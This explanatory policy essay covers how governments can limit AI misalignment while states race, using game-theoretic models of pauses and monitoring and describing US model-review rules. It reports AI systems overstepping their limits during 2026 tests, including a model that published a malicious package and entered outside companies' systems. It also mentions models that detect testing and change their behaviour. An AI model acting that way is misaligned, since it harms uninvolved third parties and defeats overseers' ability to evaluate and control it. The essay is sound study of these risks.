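# What governments can do to prevent AI misalignment while rival states compete

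## Why competition between states makes misalignment harder to prevent

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Governments can try to prevent this by setting rules for developers, testing models before release, paying for research, or ordering a slowdown. Most of these measures take time or money, so a government that expects a rival to skip them has a reason to skip them too. In practice, the rivals are the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

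### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

Misuse is a separate problem, in which a user intends harm and the system does what the user wants. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, described a spying operation of this kind in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In an ordinary software failure, a person has written faulty code or misconfigured a network, and the computer carries out the mistake.

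Misalignment arises because developers do not write a modern AI system's goals directly. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, they reward behaviour that looks like what they want. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this method. First, capable systems often earn the reward in ways the trainers did not intend. Second, many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training, so the trainers may not learn which goal they have instilled until the system meets an unfamiliar situation. Testing helps only to a limited extent, because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

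Real cases came to light between July and September 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic checked its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth case, from January. Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August and said that an outside testing firm had let the model onto the internet by mistake (CBS News, *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, The Indian Express reported.

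Anthropic's four cases are the best documented. In all of them, the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the task is to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of information. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but an ordinary misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5's actions after that are harder to blame on the misconfiguration. The model needed a phone number to sign up for an email account, so it searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number. It found none and used a free disposable email service instead. It then opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security vendor's database.

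In July, Anthropic interpreted its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that interpretation in a longer assessment in September. Researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic identified two faults: biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness, a readiness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no concealment in its four cases, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise.

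This misalignment was narrow and appeared in unusual conditions. The models had instructions to attack a computer, and the testers had switched off the normal safeguards. The developer is also assessing its own product, although METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has agreed to investigate independently. But a badly configured network cannot explain everything, because the model also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

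None of the incidents amounted to loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. As far as anyone knows, people could have ended each of Anthropic's runs at any moment, but they would have had to notice the problem first, and nobody noticed the January intrusion for about seven months. Anthropic also concedes that its pre-release testing had not indicated misalignment this severe.

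### How much time there may be

METR has also taken the closest outside look at how fast a leading developer is moving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as before, and that much of the speedup came from help from AI (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

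METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. That would be an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which accelerates progress further. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

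If the central estimate holds and a legislature takes two years to draft and pass a law, AI will make as much progress in that time as it used to make in four years.

Other evidence suggests a longer wait. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. That forecast is old, and Rendall and colleagues say that estimates have fallen quickly since. More recently, METR tested models' judgement by asking them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Progress may be doubling where a computer can check the answer but moving more slowly where research needs taste. How far gains on checkable tasks carry over into research as a whole is still unsettled, and a government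 has to choose its measures before it knows.

### Why a rival makes it harder

A state that regulates its own developers perfectly is still exposed to the mistakes of developers elsewhere, because the harm crosses borders. PyPI serves programmers everywhere, and the fifteen systems that installed the malicious package had no part in the exercise. A more capable system could do more damage. Rendall and colleagues expect that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task, could spread copies of itself through the internet much as computer viruses spread now.

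Building an AI system without regard for safety is faster and easier than building a safe one. A country that insists on testing or redesign bears the delay alone, while every country shares in the reduced risk. Companies face the same pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow the pace of improvement while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. These facts are compatible, because Amodei was asking everyone to slow down, and a company that slows down alone gives up ground to competitors who may be less careful.

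States also have trouble seeing what their rivals are doing. Analysts can count missiles and aircraft, but an AI model's capabilities are hard to measure even for people with access to the model, and its developer's caution is harder still to measure. METR had staff inside Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and its estimate of AI R&D acceleration still ranged from 1.3 to 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic had every transcript and still misjudged its models' conduct in July. A foreign intelligence service would have much less information than either METR or Anthropic.

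Together, these conditions can produce a race, in which each side cuts caution because it fears the other will get there first, even if no one wants a race. International relations scholars call this mechanism a security dilemma: the steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and provoke a response. During the Cold War, for example, the Soviet Union began in the 1960s to build interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. Soviet planners saw these as protection, but American planners saw a threat to their ability to retaliate and responded partly by fitting several warheads to each missile, enough to swamp the interceptors. The Soviet Union later did the same, and both countries ended up with more warheads aimed at them than before. In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit missile defences. They could check compliance by satellite because interceptor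 sites are large and stand in the open, but governments cannot use satellites to check whether a company has tested its AI model properly.

In an AI race, unlike the missile race, the winner could lose control of what it has built. Rendall and colleagues list this risk alongside two familiar ones, being overtaken and setting off a war. They also doubt that a full race has begun. China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its own controls on chip exports. But they worry that believing in a race could start one, since a Chinese government that hears American officials speak of a race to dominance may decide to join.

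### What people propose to do about it

Some want their country to win the race first and be careful afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country well ahead can use part of its lead for safety work at the critical moment, and can negotiate an international safety regime from strength. He also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship's rule permanent, a fear that Rendall and colleagues consider reasonable. But they object that the plan requires China to let the United States pull ahead, and then either accept American terms or be defeated without intolerable harm. The US government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. Finally, the lead would have to be long enough for the safety work, and espionage might shorten it.

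Others propose that the rivals slow down together. If both stop for the same period, neither falls behind by being cautious, which removes the main incentive to cheat on safety. Anthropic supports a version of this, a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing frontier development. Such an agreement depends on whether compliance can be verified and whether states would accept the monitoring. Even if states comply, the agreement may become less effective over time, because better algorithms are likely to eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware.

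A third camp thinks a state should slow down regardless of what its rival does. A state gains nothing from being first if it loses control of its system, and each reckless project adds to the risk of disaster, so having one fewer helps even if the rival continues. The case is stronger if the rival is not really racing and would slow down once the pressure eased. It is weakest if a single careless developer anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, because restraint elsewhere would then only postpone it. The results of formal models of AI races depend on how these effects balance.

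Some people think loss of control is so unlikely that slowing down would mainly delay medicines and economic growth, and perhaps give a hostile state a military advantage, to protect against something nobody has observed. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is by hypothesis beyond our conception. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Neither side can settle the matter on present evidence. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence available in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. The 2026 break-ins are evidence against the idea that developers reliably get the behaviour they want. They are much weaker evidence about whether a system would resist being stopped, since none of the systems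 in Anthropic's cases tried to hide.

### Three kinds of measure

Domestic measures to prevent misalignment include testing and licensing rules for AI developers and public funding for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Governments can start them at once without foreign consent. But these measures don't directly affect a rival's systems, and the delay they cause sets back only the state that adopts them. Research is a partial exception, because a published safety method can make the rival's models safer too.

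Governments can try to hold a rival back or get ahead of it through export controls on advanced chips, a national project to build superintelligence first, or threats to sabotage the rival's project. These measures can give a government more time, but they are also the most likely to set off a security dilemma, because the rival cannot easily tell whether the government will use that time for safety or for dominance.

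Measures taken jointly with a rival range from regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents to an agreed pause with inspections. These are the only measures under which both sides accept the disadvantages of caution, and they are the most affected by the difficulty of observing a rival. The categories overlap in practice. A government can give up export controls in exchange for concessions, and an agreement to pause needs domestic law to enforce it because private companies do most of the work that would have to stop.

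## What models of an AI race say about slowing down alone and together

### A two-state game

Suppose two states each choose once whether to race or hold back. Winning the whole prize is worth 1, and a catastrophe leaves both with 0. If both hold back, there is no catastrophe and they get 0.5 each. If only one races, it causes a catastrophe with probability p. Otherwise it gets 1 and the other state gets 0.1, so their expected payoffs are 1 − p and 0.1(1 − p). If both race, the probability of catastrophe rises to q, and each state's expected payoff is (1 − q)/2.

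| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if p = 0.3 and q = 0.4 | Payoff if p = 0.6 and q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Racing | Restraint | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Restraint | Racing | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Racing | Racing | 0.30 | 0.15 |

With the lower risks, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both states race and get 0.30, although both would prefer the 0.50 from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With the higher risks, a state whose rival holds back does better by holding back too (0.50 against 0.40). Mutual racing is still stable, because a state that stops alone drops from 0.15 to 0.04. Holding back is therefore the better choice if a state thinks its rival is more than about 52% likely to do the same.

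Which of these games governments are playing depends on how much risk their leaders believe there is. Evidence about misalignment can therefore make an agreement possible even if the technology and the prize stay the same, but it has to convince both governments. If one still believes the lower figures, it will race, and the worried government will expect this and race too. At p = 0.6, a state would prefer to stop alone only if q exceeded 92%.

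These payoffs are only illustrative. The published models are attempts to explain where such payoffs come from, and their results differ on how much fear of catastrophe helps.

### Close rivals and what they know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), later published in the journal AI and Society (2016). Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. Its safety level is the probability that the AI works as planned, and if the AI doesn't, a disaster hits everyone. Enmity measures how much each team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

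Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability will cut corners if it is weak, but it then wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, any two nearly level teams have a reason to cut corners, and teams are nearly level more often than they are both weak. Halving the enmity roughly halves the risk, to 19% when teams know only their own capability and 23% when they know both.

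This finding weakens the case for inspections and published test results, since both show rivals how close they are. However, it depends on the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck also affects who wins. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small advantage improves the odds. In the paper's main example, public information is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above 6. At that level, a state that is even with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of the safety scale. If cutting corners improves the odds by less than that, openness is safer, because states that find they are far apart compete less hard.

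Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated the size of its long-range missile force, which it kept hidden, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved a narrow Soviet lead, and it also set off a race. The cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but they were chosen to fit the model, so they are a weak test of it.

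Nobody has measured how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states tend to think a race is decisive when they expect fast progress. If so, METR's finding that AI is speeding up AI research weakens the case for openness, because rivals may learn most about each other when a small lead seems most valuable.

### Whether a greater danger slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) argues that states would not slow down, however bad the possible disaster. In the winner-takes-all case, a state that deploys first gets πV − (1 − π)D − I, where π is the chance that the AI is aligned, V is the prize, D is the loss from a catastrophe and I is the investment. The state that comes second gets −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so deploying first is better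 whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the AI has an even chance of being aligned and the investment is 1. Each state then prefers to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 2. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 2 + D, where D is the damage from a catastrophe. If D is 10, states will deploy for any prize between 2 and 12 even though they expect a net loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as D grows. A state that thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's has another reason to hurry, which also gets stronger as D grows. So Tan expects limited disasters not to slow the race unless they lead governments to change the payoffs.

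Tan's argument depends on someone always deploying. Tan compares only going first with going second, and assumes that the risk is the same either way. Tan defends leaving out the option of nobody deploying by saying that the race is already under way, and contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and can settle into mutual restraint if they fear misalignment enough.

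Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the missing option back. In their model, a state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, with none. A pausing state can still win, though its chances are lower, so its caution reduces the danger even while the rival races. They measure the cost of catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

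| Assumptions | Mutual pause is stable if catastrophe costs more than | A state pauses even against a racing rival if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, small leads count for a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck involved | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, small leads count for a lot | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A government can therefore support a mutual pause under any of these assumptions if it thinks losing control of superintelligence would be twice as bad as winning would be good. To pause alone, it would have to think losing control was much worse than that, unless luck matters a lot in the race. Between these two thresholds, a mutual pause and a race are both stable, as in the right-hand column of the two-state game.

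If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other uses a risky technology to try to overtake it. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), find that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use such a technology unless it first catches up.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments are becoming more afraid, citing expert letters, opinion polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. This part is less convincing because a poll of citizens is weak evidence of what a president believes, and nearly all the examples come from the United States and its partners, with little on China. Two of the contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

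In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time and react to each other, and they think their results may also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the main type they study. If the danger is intermediate, both racing and slowing down to the pace of safety research are stable. If it is high, only slowing down is stable. Each company keeps to the slower pace because it expects the other to start racing otherwise. Faster safety research also helps, because the companies then give up less by slowing down to match it.

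When rivals can respond to what they see, secrecy makes cheating more attractive, because a company that hides its internal models can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found a danger in public information, but in their model rivals learn each other's strength and then move only once. An agreement between governments would last for years, so a model in which rivals can respond is probably a better guide to it.

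The events of 2026 don't fully fit either Tan or Roussel. The heads of several other American AI companies backed Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, as Fudenberg and Koh note, but Anthropic itself was speeding up at the time. This matches the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies would slow down together but not alone, though a chief executive risks little by endorsing a joint slowdown.

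### How long a leader can pause alone

None of these models gives a government a date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tries to by modelling a leading country and a follower month by month. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity for training and running AI, doubles every six months.

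The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

Here λ is the monthly rate of catastrophe, F is how capable the AI is, v is how fast capability is rising, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The first term, h, is the danger of using an AI that capable. The second is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. A pause brings v to zero and lets S grow, but the AI already in use remains dangerous in the meantime.

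The follower makes progress in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second part is diffusion, the spread of methods from leader to follower through publication, copying, hiring or theft. In Gan's main example, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

If diffusion from the leader supplies about 80% of the follower's initial speed, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up after the leader stops, twice the original lead. It would need only six months if it kept its initial speed, but it slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, and it has to cover the last stretch mostly with its own slower research. In general, catching up takes ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months, where G is the initial gap, a is the follower's own research speed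 and δ is the diffusion rate, with a and δ held constant.

Gan assumes the 12 months rather than predicting it, taking the figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and working out how much diffusion it would require. If the follower relied only on its own research, it would catch up in six months. If it also had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

If the leading country uses the 12-month pause for safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause for the same 12 months, it falls to 27%, which is barely lower. An agreement is valuable mainly because it allows a longer pause. A leader that pauses alone for more than a year loses its lead, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, and one of 36 months lowers it to 2.3%.

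Slowing down at the wrong time can make things worse. Gan tests two rules, one that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and one that makes a developer do its research with a model several months old. The first rule lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the second lowers it to 68%. But with a follower racing, the first rule raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and the second raises it to 87%. This is because both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its AI is most capable. The follower then almost catches up and runs equally powerful AI with half as much safety research behind it.

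Spreading the delay more evenly works better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into making AI more capable and 25% into safety throughout, the global risk is 41%. If it instead goes as slowly as it can without being overtaken and keeps safety research at its normal level, the risk is 72%, most of it from the follower. A government could also lengthen its lead. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at AI companies, adds about three months before the follower catches up, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds one and a half.

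### Why an agreement weakens with time

Either country may cheat on a joint pause by secretly advancing its AI, a move called a breakout. The response window is the time the other country has to react before the breakout becomes decisive. In Gan's main example, the follower's breakout becomes decisive when its AI passes the leader's frozen AI, so the window starts at 12 months.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply. They stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, so a later breakout has more compute and goes faster. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up after 12 months of compliance, but only 5.7 after 24 months, even though neither country's visible capabilities would have changed.

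To see when the agreement fails, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the pause, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1.0 for an open race. A country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme, and both end up racing. At the start, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because a 32% chance of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average out to about 2.5, the payoff for keeping the pause. This threshold is low, and a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

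As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to catch a breakout, so they must monitor more intensively to keep the chance of catching one at 32%. Each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, because the pause is worth 1.5 more to it than racing. At the cost Gan assumes, spending reaches that limit when the window falls to 6.89 months, in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

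| Change to the example | Catch-up time the agreement needs | Last month it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 months | 10.9 |

Cheaper monitoring helps because the same budget buys more of it. In that case, the analysis applies only until month 31.8, because a breakout after that would not succeed before the pause ends at month 36. Matched safety research makes the pause itself less risky, because the agreement commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. Both countries then have more to lose by cheating and will pay more to prevent it.

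Gan wrote the model partly to test Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause. Five years is far beyond any date in the table, so such a pause would need stronger terms than those in the example, or a way to stop compute from growing.

As Gan acknowledges, the inputs are assumed rather than estimated. No evidence supports the values placed on survival, strategic control or an inspection. Small changes to the inputs greatly change when the agreement fails. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement fails in month 10.9. If the countries start out equal and a breakout becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, it fails in month 12.4, but if six months of such progress is enough, it never starts.

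The payoffs also assume a milder danger than the rest of the model. At the model's full 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching a cheat, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. More fear made restraint easier in the two-state game, but here too much fear makes restraint impossible to enforce. The dates deserve little weight. The finding that holds across Gan's variations is that a fixed gap in capability gives less and less time while compute keeps growing.

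### Assumptions behind the results

Most of these models treat a country as a single player, but several American companies compete with one another, and more competitors usually means more danger. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public. A government that wants to slow down must first be able to slow its own companies. Its leaders also have interests of their own. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election may care more about the next few years than about the country's long-term interest.

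A second assumption is that safety slows development. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from speed. But customers don't want an AI agent that breaks into the wrong company's systems, so developers have commercial reasons to fix some kinds of misalignment even in a race. Safety does slow them down when it requires long tests, delayed releases or research that becomes useful only with much stronger AI.

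Supporters of racing go further and argue that speed helps safety. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes their reasoning, which is that alignment researchers need advanced AI to study and may soon need it to do much of the research. In Gan's figures, however, a month of safety research produces as much knowledge with weak AI as with strong AI. If stronger AI makes the research much more productive, an early pause achieves less than it does in those figures.

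The most important assumption in Gan's main results is that the winner takes everything, meaning that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by intervening to stop it. Without that assumption, a leader that pauses alone for 12 months lowers the global risk only from 99% to 94%, and even a joint 24-month pause leaves it at 79%, because the follower still builds an unsafe AI. Sharing safety research then lowers the risk more than slowing down does. If the follower takes up half of what the leader learns about safety, the 12-month pause leaves a risk of 47% instead of 94%.

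Governments can also change the size of the prize to some extent. In the numerical example from Tan's model above, the suicide region disappears if the winner hands over about 45% of the prize. Other countries might not believe a promise to do this, since a country that dominated all others could refuse to share it. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) describes a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Because the leader shares them as the two go along, the deal relies less on trust in the eventual winner. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is based on a similar bargain.

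### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is a mistake even for the country most likely to win. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human-level AI is coming soon and would give its owner decisive power. They argue that racing still increases the risk of misaligned AI taking control, misuse by whoever owns the AI, preventive war by a rival that fears losing, a breakdown of institutions under rapid change, and a gradual handover of power to machines. These dangers have different causes, so a government that dismisses one still has to worry about the others. They also question whether winning would let one country dominate the rest. They argue that when a country races, its rival becomes more likely to race, while cooperation and careful deterrence make this less likely.

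They concede that racing may be justified if the rival is certain to race. The best reply, from Tan, builds on that concession by arguing that the rival is already accelerating, so a country that holds back faces the same catastrophe and also gives up the prize. A government can't safely assume otherwise, because it can't see inside the rival's laboratories and may not get a second chance if it guesses wrong.

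The reply is right that holding back is dangerous against a rival that will race regardless, but the evidence that China is such a rival is weak. Tan cites American and Chinese acceleration in 2024 and 2025 and the closure of safety teams at AI companies. These are clearer evidence of commercial haste than of a Chinese national decision to reach superintelligence first.

A leader doesn't have to go at full speed even if its rival is certain to race. Under Gan's main assumptions, a leader six months ahead can stop for up to a year to work on safety and still be in front. But it has to know how large its lead is and how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. If it thinks it can safely stop for 12 months and the true limit is 4.4, the follower will overtake it before it discovers the mistake.

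## Testing and licensing of advanced models in the United States

The Trump administration took office promising to lift rules on AI developers because it thought those rules would endanger the American lead. About eighteen months later, it was deciding when companies could release their best models. Officials call the arrangement voluntary, while critics call it licensing, a requirement that developers get government approval to release a model or even to develop one. Several bills in Congress would put such powers into law.

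### How the reviews began

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was a large advance in hacking. The White House drafted an order asking developers to show such models to the government before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called it off at the last moment. He did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

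The president signed a revised version of the May draft, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Under the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies first develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, then decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sharing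 the model with other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. The public usually gets the model later still, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes in its guide *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

All of these steps concern cyber skill, and none tests whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned model can do more damage if it is good at hacking, but a skilled model may behave well, and a reckless one may fall below the threshold. A skills test also tends to record whether the model broke into its target. An examiner who looked only at that score would have missed the problem in Anthropic's incidents, where Mythos 5 attacked systems that had no part in the exercise.

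On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version for general use. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, described a chaotic ban on foreign users, and both models became unavailable to the public. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The same day, the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *Laissez Faire Licensing*. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch.

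By mid-July, Anthropic and OpenAI also needed government approval for their lists of early users, two people familiar with the matter told the broadcaster CNBC. Anthropic had picked the organisations that could use Mythos through an initiative called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) includes both the sources' account and the White House's reply that participation was "voluntary".

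The order asked for a voluntary framework within 60 days. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. More than five weeks later, CBS News found that the White House had still not published it.

### Whether the reviews amount to licensing

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Conner runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and sets out the full argument in its *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A licensing office does the same things, but Congress has not explicitly granted these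 powers here. Companies go along because they saw what happened to Anthropic. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over whether to designate it a "supply chain risk".

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the pro-market Foundation for American Innovation, also described the order as an involuntary preapproval regime and treated the June restrictions as confirmation, so the argument does not depend on Conner's politics.

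Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The clause does not restrict powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. A company may therefore have a strong reason to accept the review even if it is free to refuse.

No published document shows a threat, so the evidence of coercion is limited to the order of events and CNBC's unnamed sources. OpenAI's statement is consistent with reluctant compliance. According to Stratfor, the company did not want this kind of government vetting to become permanent but considered its decision the best way to get wider access later.

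The secrecy leaves basic questions open. Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has a copy, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, allied testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could lose access. It is also unclear whether examiners look for misalignment, or what they do when a model performs badly. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes a critic who says that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so the people building the models may be unable to read the rules for them.

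Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published cyber test would be easier to train for. But the White House could publish the procedure and the kinds of model it covers without revealing the test. Secrecy also makes abuse harder to spot. Conner imagines a president giving one political party early access before an election, or delaying one company's model while a favoured competitor releases its own.

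Giving the NSA early access also has a drawback abroad. The agency gets a new hacking-capable model before almost anyone else, and the Chinese government cannot tell whether the agency spends the month of early access checking the model or using it. This kind of uncertainty drives a security dilemma.

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary safety accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which also develops frontier models, did not sign. The government uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) here to mean AI in general, so the accord also covers present models.

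The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed the dates with SI Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and the White House published them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Commitment | What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
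| | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal review | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External review | Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no fixed deadline, and the board meeting is only an aim. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor could find that a company fully complies with a weak standard. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026) sums up the approach in its title.

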